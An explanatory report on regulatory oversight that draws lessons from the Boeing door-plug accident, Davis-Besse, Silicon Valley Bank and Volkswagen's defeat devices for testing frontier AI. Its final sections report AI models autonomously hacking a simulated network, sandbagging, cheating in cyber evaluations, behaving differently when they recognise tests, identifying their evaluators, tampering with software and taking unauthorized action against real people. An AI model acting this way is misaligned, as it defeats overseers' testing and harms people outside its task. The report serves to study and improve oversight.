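The 2024 accident began in September 2023, when workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to replace five damaged rivets on a new 737 MAX. The rivets were beside a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. To reach them, someone had to open the plug, which meant removing the four bolts that held it in place.

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an accident investigator independent of the FAA, describes what happened next. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and made a quality inspector check the result. Nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without the bolts, and other workers covered it with insulation and wall panels. A quality inspector then signed off the job by verifying that all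 the recorded steps had signatures, which did not involve looking at the airplane. Alaska Airlines had been flying the airplane for about three months when the plug came off at around 14,800 feet, causing eight minor injuries.

### A year of routine audits and a six-week special audit

After the accident, the FAA sent a team to examine Boeing's production of the MAX, and The New York Times obtained the results from an FAA slide presentation. Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) gives the totals for Boeing and for Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselage. TheBlaze's *Boeing fails 33 FAA product audits following mid-flight panel blowout* gives the number of alleged violations at Boeing. Both articles take their figures from the Times.

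| | Routine oversight, October 2022 to September 2023 | Special audit, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 6 weeks |
| Audits of Boeing at Renton | 76, including 53 product audits | 89 product audits |
| Boeing passed / failed | no published count | 56 / 33 |
| Alleged violations at Boeing | 68 | 97 |
| Product audits at Spirit | 32 | 13 |
| Spirit passed / failed | no published count | 6 / 7 |

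Boeing failed 37% of its special audits, and Spirit failed more than half. The FAA's head said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" to include how workers managed their tools and the order in which they did their work. The special team recorded about 1.1 alleged violations per audit, compared with about 0.9 for routine inspectors. This comparison is rough because the two sets of audits differ in kind, but it suggests that the special audit stood out mainly for its intensity. The FAA did about ten times as many audits per week as usual. It had previously assigned five inspectors to the whole 737 program.

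The routine audits had also taken place in the factory, and they led to 68 alleged violations. None of these mentioned the procedure for removing parts, even though it had featured in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven found by the FAA. Boeing had substantially revised the procedure 11 times in ten years, until it was over 50 pages long and listed more situations that didn't require a removal record than situations that did. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's fixes, but workers kept removing parts without the paperwork.

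The NTSB concluded that the FAA's surveillance, audit planning and record systems could not identify repeated problems of this type, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause of the accident. The FAA's audit-planning software rated Renton high risk, but the factory's size and number of suppliers guaranteed that rating whatever inspectors found there. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew how the software chose what they should focus on. The FAA also typically destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case. The NTSB recommended keeping them longer and giving inspectors access to them when they plan audits.

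More spot checks of finished airplanes probably would not have caught the missing bolts. Airlines inspected the roughly 170 other airplanes of the same model and found every bolt in place. An inspector who opened up 20 airplanes of that model at random would have had about a 12% chance of choosing the one with missing bolts. The faulty procedure was much easier to find because it had failed many times.

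### What investigators learned from the records

The NTSB needed documents to work out when the bolts disappeared. Its investigators took statements from dozens of people and interviewed 17 production workers and managers, none of whom said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing had kept its security video for only 30 days. The investigators therefore reconstructed the timeline from badge logs, timecards, text messages and a system that staff used to ask each other for help. The plug was open by 10:53 a.m. on September 18 and was still open at 5:09 p.m. the next day. A photograph that an employee texted at about 6:39 p.m. shows it closed, with empty holes in the three places where bolts should be visible.

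Nobody inspected the plug because nobody had created the removal record that the procedure required. Boeing's system contained proper records for 62 earlier occasions when workers had opened or removed such a plug, so some workers knew what to do. But the records don't show how often workers had done so without documenting it.

Boeing's records also contradicted each other, and someone could have noticed this before the airplane left the factory. On September 17, someone wrote in the help system that workers had to create a removal record before removing the plug. The next day's entries recorded that a mechanic was opening the "door" and that access was available. Comparing these entries with the official production records would have shown that the removal record was missing. Boeing did catch an earlier discrepancy over the same rivets. A contractor recorded that he had replaced them, but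 Boeing's inspectors found that they had been "just painted over". The contractor later said he had confused two airplanes.

Like workers' compensation claims, messages that employees write to get a job done seem to be better evidence than forms they fill in to show compliance. For example, the chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, DeFazio and Larsen, relied partly on an internal record of a 2013 meeting when they accused Boeing of playing down MCAS on the MAX. A regulator needs legal power or unusual cooperation to see such material. FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* reports that the head of the NTSB told the Senate that Boeing had stonewalled requests for documents even after the door-plug accident.

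### The case for delegation

A special committee that the Transportation Secretary set up after the crashes advised against taking certification away from Boeing. It found that the FAA had followed the proper process and recommended keeping delegation and improving it, as AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification* reports. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, regulators like delegation because it gives them a pool of expertise, and most aviation authorities use it. Delegation also worked for a long time. When the review appeared in 2019, US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years.

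The review argued that even extensive delegation need not make airplanes less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with the MAX. It had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the airplane, so it could not independently judge the tests and analyses that Boeing proposed for MCAS. A regulator that delegates still needs enough experts to decide what to check itself. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, so it had in effect delegated that decision too.

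Experts also help only if they are free to refuse approval. The reviewers heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million over similar allegations at Boeing's South Carolina plant, but the problem continued. In 2025 the FAA reported that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these delegated staff to approve a noncompliant 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. It proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for this and hundreds of quality violations. A company of Boeing's size could easily decide that a delayed delivery would cost more than such a fine.

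### Reading an AI developer's documents

A regulator that reads a frontier AI developer's safety framework and test summaries is in a position much like the FAA's. The developer's employees choose the tests, run them and decide which results matter. They resemble Boeing's delegated staff, except that they have no formal duty to a regulator.

AI products also change after their safety assessments. Suppose a developer tests a coding agent that can edit only one project and concludes that it could do little damage. A month later, managers give the same agent access to the computers that train the next model. The agent's weights are the same and the test summary is still accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows. Like the FAA's flight-test staff, the team that granted the access might know about the change while the people responsible for the risk assessment do not.

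To catch this, a regulator could ask which model version, tools and permissions produced each result, then compare them with what the company is running today. It could also ask who decides when a change requires new tests. AI developers should find such comparisons easier than Boeing would have, because computers can log versions and permissions automatically, whereas a removal record existed only if a worker remembered to create it. Judging what the comparison means is harder, because an AI regulator often has little beyond the developer's own framework, while the FAA had detailed regulations and an approved design to check each airplane against.

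A regulator also cannot tell from reading a framework whether employees use it. In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary safety management system, a company-wide scheme for finding and reducing risks, because it set out the necessary processes and procedures. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB asked 15 factory workers and managers about it, and none could say what a safety management system was. An AI regulator could run a similar test in an afternoon by asking a few engineers, without warning, what their company's framework requires before they give an agent new permissions.

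## Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank

Government officials watch the same nuclear plant or large bank all year, which is closer oversight than Boeing's factory received. People who want government inspectors inside AI companies often cite this arrangement as a model. But acid nearly ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio while federal inspectors worked at the plant, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 while a team of supervisors was assigned to it.

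### The powers of resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps inspectors at every operating plant. Its regulations require the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have, as long as the inspectors follow the usual security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can read the plant's records, and the operator must give the NRC complete and accurate information.

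Resident inspectors cannot close a plant themselves. Only a senior official at headquarters can order a shutdown, and such orders are rare. In its first 28 years, the NRC shut down one operating plant this way, after catching control-room staff asleep in 1987, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Bank supervisors have similar powers. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff, and their agencies can remove its executives or order it to stop unsafe practices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Some regulators station their examiners in the bank's offices, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices because almost everything they need is on a computer.

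### How acid ate into the reactor

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo run by FirstEnergy, a steel vessel holds the fuel in hot, pressurized water. In 2002 the vessel had a carbon steel lid more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through the lid to carry the control rods. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel. When some of the nozzles cracked, water leaked onto the lid and the acid began to dissolve it.

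In March 2002, during a shutdown at Davis-Besse, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor's lid found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside it. Only the lid's lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and started to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

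### Warning signs before the discovery

The inspectors knew about several symptoms of the leak, which GAO set out in detail.

| Symptom | Normal level | Level at Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after repairs in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid deposits off the air coolers | seldom | 28 times from late 1998 to May 2001 |
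| Filters on the radiation monitors | replaced monthly | clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 |
| Rust particles in those filters | none expected | present by 1999 |

None of this exceeded the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute for unexplained leaks. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked at about a fortieth of that rate. A much larger leak caused by a faulty valve in 1998 had hidden the smaller one and given everyone an innocent explanation. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described the clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel".

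The clearest sign came during a refueling shutdown in 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy's work orders indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but much of the acid remained.

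The NRC's inspector general concluded that both residents had reviewed that report. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists the findings: the residents missed the significance of the corrosion and did not tell their regional managers about the report, so headquarters did not know about the report when it later had to decide whether to close the plant. The residents had reported other leaks and corrosion to the regional office, which did not send anyone to investigate.

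Staff elsewhere in the NRC could have interpreted the photographs. Some of them knew of experiments in which leaking acid ate through steel at up to four inches a year, but the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that few of their colleagues had heard of them. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown did not know about the agency's own bulletins on acid corrosion. The inspector general argued in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell 2004) that better-informed resident inspectors would have recognized what they were looking at.

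The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions. In 2000 the agency also stopped its inspectors from including minor issues in their reports. Because the leak was within the legal limit, it disappeared from the reports while the corrosion continued.

An NRC team thought the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, but an analysis that FirstEnergy later commissioned for an insurance dispute concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If it did form that quickly, the inspectors had no large cavity to find in 2000, although the signs of a leak would still have deserved investigation. The NRC learned of FirstEnergy's analysis in 2007 from its resident inspectors at the plant, so they were evidently useful for finding out what the company had not volunteered.

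After 2002, the NRC trained its inspectors to recognize acid corrosion and told resident inspectors to check twice a year for trends in minor equipment problems. It initially resisted GAO's advice to look for early signs that an operator's attitude to safety was slipping, because it said this would amount to managing the plant. It later changed how it reviews safety culture, according to an NRC fact sheet.

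### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

The NRC also had a chance to close Davis-Besse for a different reason. In early 2001, another plant found cracks running around its nozzles that could make a nozzle break off and leave a hole in the lid. That August, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to shut down and inspect their nozzles by December 31, or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors from the same manufacturer, and the other six had cracks.

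FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. It argued that inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 supported its case, and it sent photographs that NRC staff considered too poor to justify an exception. The company later admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*. The $28 million payment came on top of a $5.45 million civil penalty, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Both were small compared with the roughly $640 million that the shutdown and repairs cost the company.

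In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. According to the inspector general's account, a copy of which Arora (2013) attached to an email, a senior NRC manager then phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could do to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor seven degrees cooler until then and dedicate an operator to responding to an accident. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing", and the operator also had other duties.

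The next day, a manager asked a meeting of about 12 to 16 staff whether to accept the offer, and three people voted for the shutdown order instead. He then asked whether an accident was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it was not, and the NRC dropped the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent*, Long (2003), a risk analyst and one of the three dissenters, recalled that the technical reviewers had favored the order but that managers outnumbered them in the room. He had agreed that a nozzle would probably not break off in the next few weeks, which is a much weaker claim than saying the plant was safe enough to run.

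The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a major leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplying these gives a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. GAO's consultants thought this estimate was too low and so uncertain that it was of questionable value. Even so, it exceeded the risk that the NRC normally accepts. NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft was unbalanced. But Long pointed out that the estimate had a basic flaw. It covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles because FirstEnergy had ruled out dangerous cracks in the central ones, and the cavity formed beside one of the nozzles left out.

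The inspector general reached two main conclusions about the delay. The first was that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that it was safe. GAO called this a Catch-22, since nobody could prove that the nozzles leaked without shutting down the reactor to look. The second was that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money. GAO found no records to confirm or refute this, because the NRC had not documented the key meetings.

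The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected most of this criticism. He argued that safety had come first, that the cracks were within the range staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge staff by corrosion they had not known about. He was right about the cracks, and if the corrosion took years, seven more weeks added little to it. But the good outcome does not justify the standard of proof, which would have made it just as hard to close a plant whose nozzles were about to fail.

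The NRC may not have needed an order to close the plant. Some officials worried about having to defend one in court, but FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that he would have shut the plant down voluntarily before the end of December if the NRC had phoned to say it was necessary.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw more of the danger than the inspectors at Davis-Besse had. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited money from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion. The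 bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, and regulators closed it that morning.

The Federal Reserve and the state of California jointly supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's post-mortem, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). It reported that when the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (written demands that a bank fix a particular weakness), about three times as many as similar banks.

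The Fed moved Silicon Valley Bank to its program for large banks in early 2021, and that autumn supervisors issued six findings about the bank's plans for meeting withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, criticizing the board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's ratings and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that commits a bank to fixing problems. They still had not finished it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

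Examiners were slower to see how dangerous the bonds were. They noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a finding about it until November 2022. By then the bank had changed its own model to assume that customers would leave their deposits longer, which lowered the risk the model showed even though the bank still held the same bonds. As with the FAA and Boeing's safety assessment, an examiner who read only the model's results would not have seen the assumption behind them.

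Fed staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The NRC similarly had a formal goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" and wanted more proof than the law required. Barr blamed a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who denied that any such change had caused the failure. Staff recollections after a disaster are weak evidence on that point, since they give the staff an excuse, but the seven-month delay is documented.

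Finishing the memorandum in the autumn of 2022 might not have saved the bank. By the end of September, its unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about as large as its equity. Supervisors would have had to force a change in 2021, when the bank was profitable and its bonds had lost little value. Under those conditions, a bank can most easily argue that its supervisors' concerns are unfounded.

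### Seeing a problem and acting on it

The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unchecked mainly because the people who saw the symptoms did not understand them, and the information did not reach others who would have. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors understood many of the weaknesses and had the power to act, but moved too slowly. An inspection's detection rate therefore measures only part of a regulator's ability to prevent harm. Suppose that resident inspectors recognize 80% of serious problems, get 80% of those to someone with authority, and that person acts in time on half of them. The regulator then prevents only 32% of the problems from doing harm. Better inspectors who recognized every problem would raise that to only 40%.

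Specialists and training help inspectors recognize problems, but making a regulator act is harder. One approach is to remove some of its discretion. American law already requires regulators to restrict a bank whose capital falls below certain levels. This did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. The NRC's one-gallon limit on leaks had the same defect, since measured leakage stayed below the limit while the danger grew. A deadline might work better. For example, if a company has not fixed a serious finding in six months, the finding could go automatically to a senior official, who would have to impose a restriction or publish a reason for not doing so.

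### Evidence that closer supervision works

Spectacular failures are a biased sample because the public rarely hears about the banks that supervisors kept out of trouble. To avoid this bias, economists have looked for similar banks that received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their riskiness.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district, so a bank that ranks near the top of one district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger rivals. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

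Other studies compare banks that received more supervision with banks that received less. Regulators examined banks above a certain size every 12 months and some smaller banks only every 18. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2014) compared banks on either side of the cutoff and found that more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and raised profits. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied savings institutions whose regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Roughly three quarters of the office's supervisory staff quit instead of moving, and the institutions they had overseen took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

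Who does the supervising matters too. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The banks could hardly have changed on that schedule, so many of the ratings must have depended on the examiner.

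These studies are fairly good evidence that closer supervision reduces ordinary banking risks. But they compare amounts of supervision, so they don't test whether it matters that inspectors work on the premises. They also concern risks that examiners know well, such as bad loans. An inspector at an AI developer would more often be like the residents at Davis-Besse, who saw a symptom that only a few specialists understood.

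### Capture and cooling-off rules

Regulators who work closely with a company may begin to put its interests ahead of the public's, which is known as regulatory capture. Some hope for a well-paid job there, and others come to see things as the company does after months of talking mainly to its staff. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect because outsiders rarely learn what a supervisor decided to overlook.

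After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks where they were stationed. One employee had seen regulatory capture begin within three weeks of starting the job.

US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. Regulators also rotate staff. Bank supervisors often change assignments after five years, and the NRC limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Rotation can lose useful knowledge, since an inspector new to Davis-Besse in 2000 might not have known that the plant used to lose far less water.

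These rules deal with personal loyalty and ambition, which may not be the main problem. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. NRC officials considered FirstEnergy's costs openly, in keeping with the agency's own goals, and a cooling-off rule would not have stopped them.

Such a rule would also be harder to design for AI. A bank examiner who has to avoid one bank for a year can work at thousands of others. An AI inspector barred only from the developer they had inspected could take what they knew straight to one of its few competitors. Barring inspectors from every frontier developer might deter many of the people best qualified for the job.

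## Volkswagen, AI models and tests that can be recognized

A regulator that tests a product itself does not have to trust the company's records. American regulators required laboratory tests of every new car model, yet from 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized when a car was being tested and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Governments now test AI models before release, and some of those models can also recognize a test.

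### How Volkswagen passed the laboratory test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In the certification test, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. Diesel engines have trouble meeting the nitrogen oxide limit because adjusting them to produce less soot or use less fuel tends to increase their nitrogen oxide emissions.

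Volkswagen got around this trade-off with a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was being tested and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company eventually told regulators that the engines had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The laboratory results in the certification file were therefore accurate, but Volkswagen had concealed that the cars ran differently outside the tests.

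Regulators knew that manufacturers might do this. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, lists American cases going back to 1973, when Volkswagen was among the accused. Manufacturers also had to test cars they had already sold, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory in Michigan. Neither program found a problem. European governments relied more on testing before sale, and they missed the deception too. The standard test had almost no chance of detecting this kind of cheating, and Yacobucci concluded that non-standard testing was needed to reveal it.

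### Measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had seen reports of European diesels that passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to check diesels sold in America, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions center. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report fitting three cars with portable instruments and driving them on five routes in California, through city traffic, on highways and up and down a mountain. They called the cars A, B and C, but the center later identified them, and two were Volkswagens. California's regulator also tested the Volkswagens on rollers in its laboratory.

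| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| VW Passat | about 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | not tested in California's laboratory | within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Innocent explanations were hard to find. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, while the engines in the road tests were already warm. The researchers had also checked all three cars for faults and found none. The BMW mostly met the limit, so it was possible for a car to meet it on the road.

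Even a road test under easy conditions could have missed the problem. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers an hour.

The road measurements could not explain the discrepancy. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, and other manufacturers' diesels had exceeded the limits on the road without anyone accusing those companies of using defeat devices. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. It told regulators that the cause was a software problem that a recall would fix. It did not admit to the defeat devices until September 2015, after the EPA and California had demanded an explanation. CAFEE credits California with carrying the investigation forward.

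The EPA then warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for defeat devices. More tests soon found evidence of them in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Its offenses included lying to investigators and obstructing justice.

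The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can buy a car and drive it. But only regulators could make the company explain the researchers' findings. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model without the developer's cooperation.

### What government testers receive

The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier AI systems in its first two years. It described its methods in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute tests whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, whether it could act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, and how easily an attacker could get around the model's safeguards. Testers begin with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, experts may spend several weeks probing the model or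 measuring how much better people perform a task with its help.

To do this well, the institute wants a "helpful only" version of the model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and retrain the model. Without such access, a tester could mistake a refusal for an inability. The institute also asks for the developer's own test results and suggests that developers promise not to log its queries. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, which would make the test as predictable as the EPA's schedule of speeds.

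The work has since expanded beyond testing for dangerous abilities. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute sometimes works with its American counterpart, CAISI. In late 2024 the two tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 under an agreement to share access to models. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber abilities.

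The AI Security Institute treats these tests as snapshots of what a model can do. They do not certify that a model is safe, and in 2024 the institute considered the science too immature for such certification.

### Checking OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security. The institute had planted a weakness in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in this one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute then let three OpenAI models attack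 the network without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the institute, said it had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

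OpenAI had already concluded that these models were dangerous. According to OpenAI, its highest cyber rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI at first could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, and by early September had announced that it did. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. The institute said its results supported both ratings.

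The results fit the second condition much better than the first, since Zero Energy is one simulated network and not many real ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Still, the test is good evidence for the rating, because testers outside OpenAI designed the target and a model that could not plan attacks on a well-defended network would have been very unlikely to succeed 12 times out of 12.

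The institute confirmed this claim in a short test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 10 to 13. The claim was unusually easy to check because OpenAI was saying that its model was dangerous. Regulators will more often have to check a developer's claim that a model is not dangerous.

### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model breaks into a network once, it has the ability to do so under those conditions, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and easier simulation by the AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

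In general, a model that succeeds with probability *s* on each independent attempt will fail all of *n* attempts with probability

$$(1-s)^n$$

A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices they would cost less than $20,000.

Running the test more often does not help if the setup limits the model. The AI Security Institute found that letting agents use more computing power changed which tasks they could solve. Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside evaluator, reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones. The same model broke into Zero Energy in every run that finished. The two results are compatible, but someone who had seen only the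 "Elite" result might have thought OpenAI's rating too high. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers also have to read the transcripts of successful runs to check whether the model really did what its score implies.

Volkswagen's laboratory results proved that the cars could run cleanly, but the regulator wanted to know whether they usually did. Many questions about AI safety also concern what a model usually does. When a model follows its instructions throughout a test, the tester learns that it can behave well but has to infer how it will behave elsewhere, and that inference fails if the model can distinguish tests from other situations.

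### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It is easiest to notice when the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all did this during evaluations, according to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing.

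A model's remark about being tested does not show that it would otherwise have acted differently. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behavior changes. Apollo and OpenAI did this in 2025 by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through tests for covert misbehavior. When they removed its speculation about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

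Someone who relied on the unedited reasoning in the first experiment would have underestimated the misbehavior by almost half. This distortion is far larger than the one inspectors caused in American hospitals, but far smaller than the Jetta's. Researchers design such tests to elicit misbehavior, so neither rate measures how often o3 would have misbehaved in ordinary use.

Models can also show signs of recognizing a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for such signs in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found them 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being tested only 0.8% of the time. An inspector who read only its reasoning would have missed most of these cases. Anthropic later used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and 16% of the resulting explanations showed signs that the model recognized a test, though it had never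 said so. The two tools work differently, so the higher figure is not evidence that this awareness is increasing.

Test environments can contain many clues about who runs them. The AI Security Institute ran an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research platform. The agent identified the institute by name despite the institute's initial countermeasures. It also identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

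A model that recognizes a test might behave worse, attacking more freely because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody could get hurt. This might partly explain why, in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered more often than earlier OpenAI models with software that other people would install. But testers cannot dismiss such behavior as play-acting, because during a routine cyber test in 2026 the institute discovered that its agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

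### The case for white-box access

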